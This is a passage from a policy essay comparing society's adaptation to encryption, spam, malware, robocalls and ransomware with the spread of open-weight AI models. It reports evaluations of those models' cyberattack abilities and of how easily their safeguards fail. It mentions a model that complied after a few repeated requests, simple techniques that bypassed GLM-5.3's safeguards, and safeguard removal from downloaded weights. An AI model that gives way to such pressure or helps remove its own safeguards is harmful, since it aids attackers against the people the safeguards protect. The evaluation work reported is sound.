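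Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export consumer products with keys of any length after a single government review, except to a few countries under sanctions. Anyone could post public source code after notifying the government. Officials gave way partly because they risked losing in court and partly because American companies were losing business to foreign rivals that could sell strong encryption freely. The police had not yet shown that they could manage without the controls. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adapting to a technology from changing it or limiting its spread. The government had tried to change encryption or limit its spread for nine years, and adaptation became the main policy only after that failed.

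### How investigators adapted

Blaze points out that, according to the US courts' annual report on criminal wiretaps, investigators encountered encryption in only 6 of 3,194 cases in 2010, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He thinks modern encryption is very good at stopping governments from collecting everyone's messages but protects a particular suspect much less, because the readable message or its key nearly always exists on some computer that investigators can access.

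Encryption has since become a greater obstacle to wiretaps. In 2012 investigators reported for the first time that they had been unable to decipher messages, in four cases. In 2019 they encountered encryption in more than 450 of 3,225 wiretaps and could not decipher the messages in over 400 of those. By then, messaging had moved to apps such as WhatsApp, which made end-to-end encryption standard in 2016. Only the sender and the recipient can read a message encrypted this way, so the company carrying it cannot give investigators a readable copy. The 2019 figures probably understate the problem, because investigators seldom apply for a wiretap that they know will be useless.

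Police have come to rely more on evidence other than intercepted messages. Encryption hides what people say, but a phone company or app provider can often see who contacted whom, when and from where. This metadata can place a suspect at a crime scene or reveal an accomplice. Police also search phones and online backups, where messages are often readable. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help it unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the request after an outside company found a way in. Many police forces now buy tools for unlocking phones.

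Courts can also authorise investigators to hack. EncroChat sold modified phones that were popular with drug gangs. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into its system and installed software on the phones that copied messages before they were sent. By June 2023 this had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide, according to Europol, the European Union's police agency.

The FBI took over the business behind ANOM, another supposedly secure phone. An informant who was developing it offered it to the bureau and helped distribute it to criminals, who recommended it to one another. The phones sent the police a copy of every message. By the time the operation ended in June 2021, the police had read 27 million messages from more than 12,000 devices and arrested over 800 people. ANOM gave the government the kind of access it had wanted from Clipper, but it worked because its users didn't know about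 the spare key and the general public never depended on it.

These methods take more work than a wiretap, so investigators have to choose their targets. Civil liberties groups see that as an advantage. Police hacking depends on vulnerabilities that the software's maker has not fixed. If companies use AI models to find and fix most of the flaws in their software, as Mozilla has begun to do with Firefox, they may also shut out investigators.

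### Evidence that is still lost

Officials say too many cases still go unsolved, but they have damaged their argument with poor statistics. The FBI repeatedly told Congress and the public that it had been unable to open 7,775 phones and other devices in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 it admitted it had counted many devices more than once because it had drawn on three overlapping databases. An internal estimate put the true figure at about 1,200. Neither number shows how many of the devices held evidence investigators could not get elsewhere.

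The argument is strongest for child sexual abuse. Many companies compare users' pictures with a list of known abuse images and report any matches, which sometimes leads the police to a child who is still in danger. Companies can't do this with messages they are unable to read. Meta began to make end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger in December 2023. The following year the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, recorded about 29 million incidents, down from 36 million, and linked much of the fall to Meta's change. Most reports don't lead to an arrest, so the number of missed cases is unknown, but at least some of the lost reports very likely mattered.

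Email providers could contain spam because they saw everyone's mail. End-to-end encryption deliberately prevents providers from reading messages, and the other methods only partly make up for that. In 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a child-abuse site whose visitors used anonymity software, and ran it for about two weeks while sending them code that revealed their locations. The operation led to hundreds of arrests, but people exchanged abuse images on the site while the FBI ran it.

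Security researchers object that nobody has found a way to give investigators access to encrypted data without also helping criminals and foreign spies, though they don't generally deny that encryption keeps some evidence from the police. Blaze and 14 others argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that building in access makes software more complicated, and therefore more likely to contain flaws, and that whoever holds the keys becomes a target. They also asked what a company should do when an authoritarian government demands the same access. Intruders had already exploited this kind of access in 2004 and 2005, when they used the wiretapping features in a Greek phone network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

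Freeh's prediction that encryption would devastate law enforcement has not come true. The US violent crime rate is well below its 1997 level, although encryption is now almost universal. The remaining harm falls heavily on abused children, who had no say in whether to accept it.

### The dispute since 2024

In 2024 US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into several American phone companies. Among other things, the hackers had reached systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law required the companies to make their networks easy to tap, and Zimmermann had criticised the FBI's plans for it in testimony in 1993. In December 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI also recommended encryption, but it still wanted companies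 to be able to open messages for a court, as it had for decades.

In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to the online backups that users could protect with end-to-end encryption, including those of people outside Britain. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers instead of building a way in. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported a new order that covered only British users. As a result, people in Britain still have weaker protection for their backups than people in most other countries.

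In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting courts and other authorities order companies to search private messages for abuse images, even in encrypted apps. To comply, an encrypted app would have to check each picture on the sender's phone before encrypting it. Opponents called the proposal "chat control" and warned that governments could later extend the searches to other material. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory searches from their version of the law and kept voluntary ones. Talks with the European Parliament on a final law continued into 2026.

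### How far the comparison with AI goes

Encryption programs and model weights are both files that anyone can copy, and the PGP investigation showed how little a government can do once such a file has spread. But frontier models are harder to make from scratch. Zimmermann wrote PGP from published papers, and many other programmers could have done the same, while only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. A government therefore has a better chance of influencing whether somebody publishes one.

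Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can conceal a drug deal, but somebody still has to obtain the drugs, meet the buyer and handle the money, and each step leaves traces that the police can follow. Investigators had to find other ways of getting evidence. A general AI model, by contrast, can be used against other people, for example to write an exploit or a fraudulent message to a particular victim. Adapting to open models therefore also requires potential victims to protect themselves. They far outnumber investigators and often have less money and skill than the FBI.

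Widespread encryption also reduces harm by making people harder to rob and spy on. A thief who intercepts an encrypted password, for example, gets nothing useful. More copies of a capable AI model, by contrast, help attackers as well as defenders.

Security engineers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues that publishing a design lets outsiders find its flaws and teaches other designers what to avoid, and it draws lessons from this for AI. Blaze's discovery of a weakness in the Clipper chip supports this argument, since the NSA had kept most of the chip's details secret and still missed the weakness.

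But an open-weight model has no equivalent of an encryption user's key, which stays secret even when the program is published. Outside researchers can show how easily people remove the model's safeguards, but the developer can apply those findings only to its next model.

### Export controls on model weights

The United States first tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule in its last days. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The threshold was 10^26 calculations in training, which few models had reached by then. The rule exempted published weights. Its drafters also did not want to control closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open model would have reduced the number of closed models covered. The Trump administration announced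 in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

The government has since shown that export controls can stop a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication. The same order could not have recalled an open-weight model.

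China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licences for open-source exports. It would also let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps.

The encryption rules of the 1990s failed most visibly when applied to free software that anybody could download. Recent controls on AI have concentrated on closed models. So the history of PGP is good evidence that a government would struggle to stop published weights from circulating, but we can learn little from it about controls on unpublished models.

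The Bernstein case also offers less support for publishing model weights than for publishing source code. The judges who sided with Bernstein stressed that people could read his source code. No human reads a model's billions of weights to learn the developer's ideas, so a court could well decide that free speech protects them less.

### Replacing encryption that had worked

Society has to keep adapting to encryption because the mathematics behind it can turn out to be weaker than people thought. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A day later, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption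 threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found weaknesses in encryption algorithms while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government first, did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards to stop customers from using the models to develop attacks that exploit such weaknesses.

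The remedy is to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share the newly found weaknesses. Engineers had started work on them years earlier to resist quantum computers, which could one day break RSA and similar systems. A replacement was ready because the defenders had prepared well, but they were also lucky that it worked against a threat it wasn't designed for.

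Installing the replacement will take years. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the whole change (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027. For systems that can't change yet, the NSA suggests using longer keys of the existing kind in the meantime. Security experts urged businesses to stay calm but move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

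The switch can protect only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and no update can protect those copies. Software patches can't retrieve stolen files either, but the theft of encrypted messages may be discovered many years after they were sent.

The new standards may not be permanent either. Most of them depend on mathematical structures called lattices, and on 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. The attack has no practical effect today, but the company said it lowered long-term confidence in some of these systems. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Organisations therefore need systems that let them replace one method with another without rebuilding everything around it.

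Anthropic and OpenAI could hold back their discoveries because they had not released the models that made them. They point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If somebody publishes an open-weight model that can find these weaknesses before the switch is complete, attackers could use it against systems that still depend on the old mathematics.

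## What made adaptation succeed

Police adapted to encryption one investigation at a time, while Google can improve spam filtering for every Gmail user at once. Comparing the cases shows which differences like this one affected whether adaptation succeeded.

### The cases side by side

The second column counts the years from when a tool or its misuse became widespread to the first defence that clearly worked.

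| Case | Years to a working defence | Worst single event | Who adapted | Chokepoint | Who paid | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press photographs | 0 (1990) | Reuters withdrew 920 pictures | News organisations | Editors and employers | Publishers | Sexual deepfakes, real evidence dismissed as fake |
| Scientific images | 12 at one journal (1990–2002) | Hwang stem-cell fraud | A few journals, volunteers | Acceptance by a journal, seldom used | Journals, volunteers | Thousands of unreliable papers |
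| Spam | About 14 (1994–2008) | Theft of over $100 million from Google and Facebook | Email providers | Mail providers, card-processing banks | Providers and recipients | Targeted fraud |
| Viruses and worms | About 17 (1987–2004) | NotPetya, about $10 billion | Microsoft, antivirus companies, administrators | Windows defaults and updates | Mostly customers | Attacks on organisations that patch slowly |
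| Public hacking tools | About 21 (1995–2016) | WannaCry, if leaked tools count | Software makers, researchers | The official version of each program | Google, software makers, volunteers | Unpatched and unsupported devices |
| Encryption | About 4 (2016–2020) | None clearly due to encryption | Police and courts | Suspects' phones | Taxpayers | Lost evidence, especially of child abuse |

The start and end dates are judgement calls, and some of them greatly change how long adaptation appears to have taken. Police broke into EncroChat four years after WhatsApp made end-to-end encryption standard, but 29 years after PGP appeared. The count for hacking tools runs from SATAN to Google's OSS-Fuzz service, but it would be only five years if it ended with CERT's 45-day disclosure deadline. Newsrooms needed no time because they already had a rule against doctoring pictures.

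### Six candidate conditions

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. Their answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether an effective fix exists, how many people will work on one, and how easily it spreads. Together with the historical cases, this suggests six conditions that may have made adaptation succeed:

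1. Society could survive any single incident.
2. Early misuse was visible and frequent enough to learn from.
3. A few parties controlled a chokepoint and had reason to act.
4. Fixes could spread faster than attacks changed.
5. The tool's abilities stayed fairly stable for years.
6. Defenders gained from the same tool.

Six cases are too few to show how much each of the six conditions matters, because the conditions can be present or absent in 64 combinations. An argument that a condition matters therefore needs a plausible mechanism as well as a few cases that fit.

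**Survivable incidents.** Society survived the worst event in all six cases. Even Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya. The cases therefore provide no evidence of how society would cope with a harm it might not survive, such as an engineered pandemic. Survival also did not guarantee a response. Science survived the Hwang fraud, but most journals still did not check images afterwards.

**Visible misuse.** Spam is easy to learn from because recipients can see and report it. Paul Graham's filter needed about 4,000 examples. Altered western blots, by contrast, went unnoticed for years, and journals responded slowly. How much a defender sees also depends on how many targets it watches. If an attack hits one organisation in 1,000 each year, a single hospital would see one every 1,000 years on average, while a provider serving a million organisations would see about three a day. But visibility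 did not guarantee action. Word macro viruses were notorious long before Microsoft blocked macros from the internet by default.

**A chokepoint and a reason to use it.** Microsoft's delay also shows that whoever controls a chokepoint needs a reason to use it. Journals could have refused papers with altered images all along, and card networks could have shut out more scammers than they did. The parties that acted had something to lose, whether users (email providers), reputation (newspapers) or large customers (Microsoft). The police are an exception, since they found no single chokepoint for encrypted messages but still managed fairly well by running many separate operations, though at a high cost per case.

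**Adaptation succeeded when fixes spread in time.** Spam filters did, but the patch against the Slammer worm did not reach enough machines in time. Fixes for locks spread even more slowly. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant replacing locks building by building.

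Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than software. In 2019, for example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect such fakes, but it would have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people.

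**Adaptation was easier when the tool stayed stable.** Virus defences built for floppy disks worked until macros and email gave viruses faster ways to spread. Software that looks for duplicated blots lost much of its value once forgers could generate new ones. But stability mattered less where defenders could update quickly. The large mail providers kept up when spammers switched to botnets and varied their wording. Fuzzers also improved enormously after 1990 without overwhelming defenders, who used the improved versions too.

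**Shared benefits.** Supporters of open models often stress that defenders can use them too, and fuzzers are the best precedent. But mail users and network administrators contained much of the harm from bulk-mailing software and worms without gaining anything from either. Access to a tool also does little for people who lack the time to act on its findings, as Dan Farmer's survey of insecure websites showed. Some technologies have hardly any benefit to share. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

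The most informative comparisons are between defenders who faced the same technology. In 2008 the Storm botnet sent the same advertisements to Gmail and to small mail domains, but only Gmail stopped nearly all of them. In 2017 home users and English hospitals had access to the same patch against WannaCry, but the hospitals suffered far more. The Journal of Cell Biology, which screened its images, published far fewer duplicated images than the International Journal of Oncology. These defenders differed in other ways too, but the successful ones all had somebody who could apply a defence to everyone at once and was willing to pay for it. The best-supported explanation is therefore that somebody with a reason to act controlled a chokepoint, and that fixes spread quickly.

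### Whether exposure caused the adaptation

The argument from history combines the claim that society adapted after a tool spread with the claim that it adapted because the tool spread. The first is a reason not to panic about a model that somebody has already released. The second would be a reason to release one, since the release itself would make society safer.

Some evidence supports the second claim. The Morris worm led to the founding of CERT, Code Red and Nimda preceded Bill Gates's security memo, and Google launched OSS-Fuzz in response to Heartbleed. Software makers also patch a flaw sooner once it is public. Without these shocks, the money and attention would probably have come later.

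But hospitals had been living with worms for as long as Microsoft had, and exposure did not make them safe. Exposure showed people what needed fixing, and other things determined whether anyone fixed it:

- **Investment.** Google could pay for OSS-Fuzz, while volunteer maintainers who knew about the same kinds of flaws could not have afforded such a service.
- **Market concentration.** A few companies handled most email, so they could make sender authentication compulsory.
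- **Liability.** Software makers had less reason to hurry because their licences shielded them from claims. Visa's threat of fines had the opposite effect on banks that served illegal pharmacies.
- **Law.** The CAN-SPAM Act did little to reduce spam, but the Take It Down Act gave platforms a duty to remove intimate images that many victims could not have enforced themselves.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) similarly says of resilience in general that governance and public policy affect whether a society's resources protect it. Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation to AI by default, but think that adapting enough will take foresight and considerable investment.

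Some defences also came before the harm. The Associated Press banned digital manipulation in the year Photoshop went on sale, and engineers designed post-quantum encryption before anyone had a quantum computer that could break existing encryption. Even the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may be a less clear example of learning from a shock than they seem. An article from RWTH Aachen University in Germany calls it "too simple" to say that they convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

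Defenders can also learn from a tool without everyone having it, as CERT did with its test copy of SATAN and Mozilla did with Claude Mythos Preview. Full release reaches defenders whom nobody thought to invite, such as a volunteer who maintains an obscure but widely used program, but it reaches attackers at the same time.

### Robocalls

Robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded message, are a rarely cited precedent for open AI models. They resemble spam because software made them almost free to send and a few companies carry most of them. Since June 2021, large American phone companies have had to sign calls digitally so that the receiving company can check the caller's number, much as DKIM does for email.

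The number of robocalls in the United States has hardly changed. The call-blocking company YouMail counted 45.9 billion in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that the annual total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for the next five years, and was 52.5 billion in 2025. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the total for the 12 months to July 2026 was 48.7 billion, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022, but July was the busiest month in a year.

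These totals include calls that people want, such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 2.13 billion of July's 4.35 billion calls, or 49 percent. The trend in complaints is more hopeful. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received about 5 million reports of unwanted calls in the 2021 fiscal year and 48 percent fewer in 2025, although complaints had risen since 2024. Better blocking and call labels may have reduced the nuisance, or people may have given up complaining. Americans still received 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them, according to *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026). Attorneys general in all 50 states were pressing for stronger federal rules.

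Phone companies control a chokepoint, but they have had less reason than email providers to use it, and filtering calls is harder than filtering email. They earn money from carrying calls, and for years American rules required them to connect nearly every one. A phone company has to decide whether to connect a call before anyone has spoken, whereas an email filter can read the message first. Some older lines also drop the signature used to verify the caller's number, and a scammer can rent a genuine number.

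### Ransomware

Ransomware became much worse even after decades of experience with it. In 1989 a biologist mailed about 20,000 floppy disks containing a program that hid the user's files and demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. The scheme failed because experts could easily reverse the damage and the police could trace the address.

Two later technologies removed these weaknesses. With public-key encryption, the program on the victim's computer needs only the public key, so nobody can recover the secret key by studying the program. Cryptocurrency let criminals collect money without going through a bank, which the police could have asked to freeze the funds. Encryption, which people usually list among the successes, therefore contributed to the ransomware problem.

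Companies responded by keeping better backups. In 2019, gangs began copying files before locking them, then threatening to publish the copies, which a backup can't prevent. In February 2024, a gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. The attack disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country and exposed the data of about 190 million people. Change Healthcare's owner paid a $22 million ransom.

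Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransom payments fell from a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $820 million in 2025. But the number of victims named by gangs rose by about half in 2025. Fewer victims now pay, which is a success for backups, police advice and faster recovery. Those who refuse still have to rebuild their systems, though, and a hospital may have to turn patients away in the meantime.

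### Which technologies people remember

Robocalls and ransomware belong to the history of dual-use software as much as Photoshop does, but a writer arguing that society adapts has reason to leave them out. Such a selection can mislead even if every example is accurate. Suppose society coped well with 10 of 20 technologies and badly with the other 10, and writers cite six of the successes and one of the failures. A reader would see a success rate of 86 percent (six of seven) when the true rate was 50 percent.

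Whether a case counts as a success also depends on what it includes. Photo editing looks like a success if the case covers newspapers and a failure if it covers sexual images. Viruses look manageable if ransomware counts as a separate problem.

People who favour restriction choose their examples too, and often begin with nuclear weapons. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) openly chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already citing them. Choosing cases this way is good for checking popular arguments, but it can't show how often societies cope with a dangerous technology.

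### The record of restriction

Supporters of open models can fairly reply that restriction often failed too, and that its harms should also be counted. The encryption controls cost American companies sales without stopping determined users, and Vermeer adds that they damaged trust in the government. They also left behind weak encryption, and in 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities linked to it in TETRA, a radio system that emergency services use in many countries.

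Restriction has sometimes worked too. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. In the 1970s biologists worldwide paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Even the encryption controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad.

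Vermeer attributes the successes largely to physical materials that governments could monitor and to broad agreement about the danger. Appeals for restraint did less where these were missing. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 despite earlier warnings from other researchers, and AI developers, even many who had signed it, ignored a 2023 call to pause their work. Vermeer warns that controlling physical equipment may not work for AI if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

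Governments have rarely tried to ban open software as such. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out that past bans concerned narrow functions, such as strong encryption or unlocking DVDs. Those bans, like the PGP case, therefore offer little evidence about rules for models not yet published.

### How to choose and test a comparison

Historical comparisons can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what had failed, and make ambitious proposals for AI seem possible. These uses don't require a close resemblance between the technologies, but the claim that society will adapt to open models does, because it depends on the same causes producing the same result.

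Hatz also lists the limits of such reasoning. Nobody can rerun history without the policy in question, a single case proves little, and the surviving records may be biased. AI also changes so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

People can easily compare releasing an AI model to disclosing a software flaw without noticing that the comparison assumes a patch is possible. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) recommended borrowing good practices from computer security where they fit AI. A year later, OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. One of two students who had replicated the model objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, whereas people who find software flaws often wait only about one. But they wait so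 that the software's maker can write a patch, and nobody could write a patch that would protect readers from convincing fake text.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 comparisons, from electricity to nuclear weapons, and warns that each draws attention to some policies and away from others. It suggests considering several before choosing one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) usefully limits its own comparison. It uses the history of tobacco and oil companies to argue for transparency, but states that it is not attributing those companies' motives to AI developers.

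The next step is to check whether what caused the earlier success is also present in the new case. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended open models by pointing to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) accepts that outsiders can look for faults in an open model, as they do in Linux. But someone who finds a fault in Linux can often trace its cause and submit a repair, which then reaches every user through the official version. Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data often can't find out why it behaves badly or contribute a reliable repair to the original. They can, however, remove the safeguards from their own copy, sometimes for less than $200.

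Another way to test a supposed cause is to find a second case that shares it and see whether the outcome was the same. Digital signatures helped email providers block forged messages, but they worked less well for telephone calls because phone companies had less reason to block calls and less information for deciding which ones to block. Both differences were visible before any phone company began signing calls.

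## How long open models leave for adaptation

Two of the six conditions for successful adaptation concern time. Fixes have to spread faster than attacks change, and the tool has to stay much the same while defenders learn how people misuse it. For open AI models, both depend largely on the open-model lag, the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

### The adaptation buffer

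The most capable models cost more to train every year, but the abilities of older models get cheaper to reproduce. Jack Clark's estimates imply that the cost of training GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, an ability that first cost $100 million would cost about $30 million a year later and less than $3 million after three years.

For this reason Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed ability. A government that wants to limit who can build the world's largest computing clusters has only a few organisations to watch. To keep anyone from having a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the price of building such a model falls. She compares this to a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch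 everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

Toner therefore expects dangerous abilities to spread, and treats the time before they do as an adaptation buffer, when people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure change their security practices, building the newest models into defensive products and planning for recovery. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and better testing can lengthen it by showing sooner that an ability is coming.

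She doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or the necessary changes could be too hard to make in time. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Society has long experience with powerful tools in the wrong hands, but it has never dealt with machines more capable than humans, and she is much less hopeful about adapting to those.

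### What the AI Security Institute measured

The best measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones concern hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper compares two Chinese open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had put it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

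AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

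The other main test, "The Last Ones", was an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, so the headline range describes the best open model rather than open models in general.

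The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so one Opus 4.5 attempt cost as much as about 45 with V4-Pro. Actual costs may differ, because AISI ran the open models through other suppliers.

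V4-Pro's safeguards were only a minor obstacle. The model sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, but it complied after a few more requests.

AISI did not try everything that might have improved the open models' scores, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It gives less weight to the network attacks than to the narrow tasks, since it had few simulated networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results cover only hacking and do not show how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose abilities had jumped in April 2026.

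The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. They asked it to write exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and to attack the same simulated network. These results come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and, for the leading models' exploit score, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

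| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-writing score | 24 percent | 32 percent | 76 percent |
| Exploits that could run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

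This wide gap is compatible with a lag of only a few months, because the lag measures how long ago the best closed models were at the open models' level, and closed models had improved enormously since then. Defenders who had Mythos Preview in July were therefore far ahead of anybody using an open model, but they could not tell from the lag how long that advantage would last.

The gap may exist because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude, according to The Decoder. The US government has accused Moonshot of doing this. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned little about hacking from those answers. If this is right, safeguards on closed models may also lengthen the lag by keeping dangerous examples out of rivals' training data.

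The next open model narrowed the gap within weeks. In mid-August Z.AI announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests.

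Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.AI. But Epoch AI, an independent research group, places GLM-5.3 only slightly lower than they do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result yet for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

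Epoch's figures give a lag of 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch counted back from October, while AISI counted back from each open model's release, so this doesn't mean the lag has grown since AISI's study. If Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in late August as planned, the lag at release was about five months.

The lag in general ability may be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index that covers many kinds of task. When its weights came out on 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that had been public for 64 days. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. For other major open releases since 2024, Raschka found lags at release of roughly two to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which takes the side of open models,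 estimates an average lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

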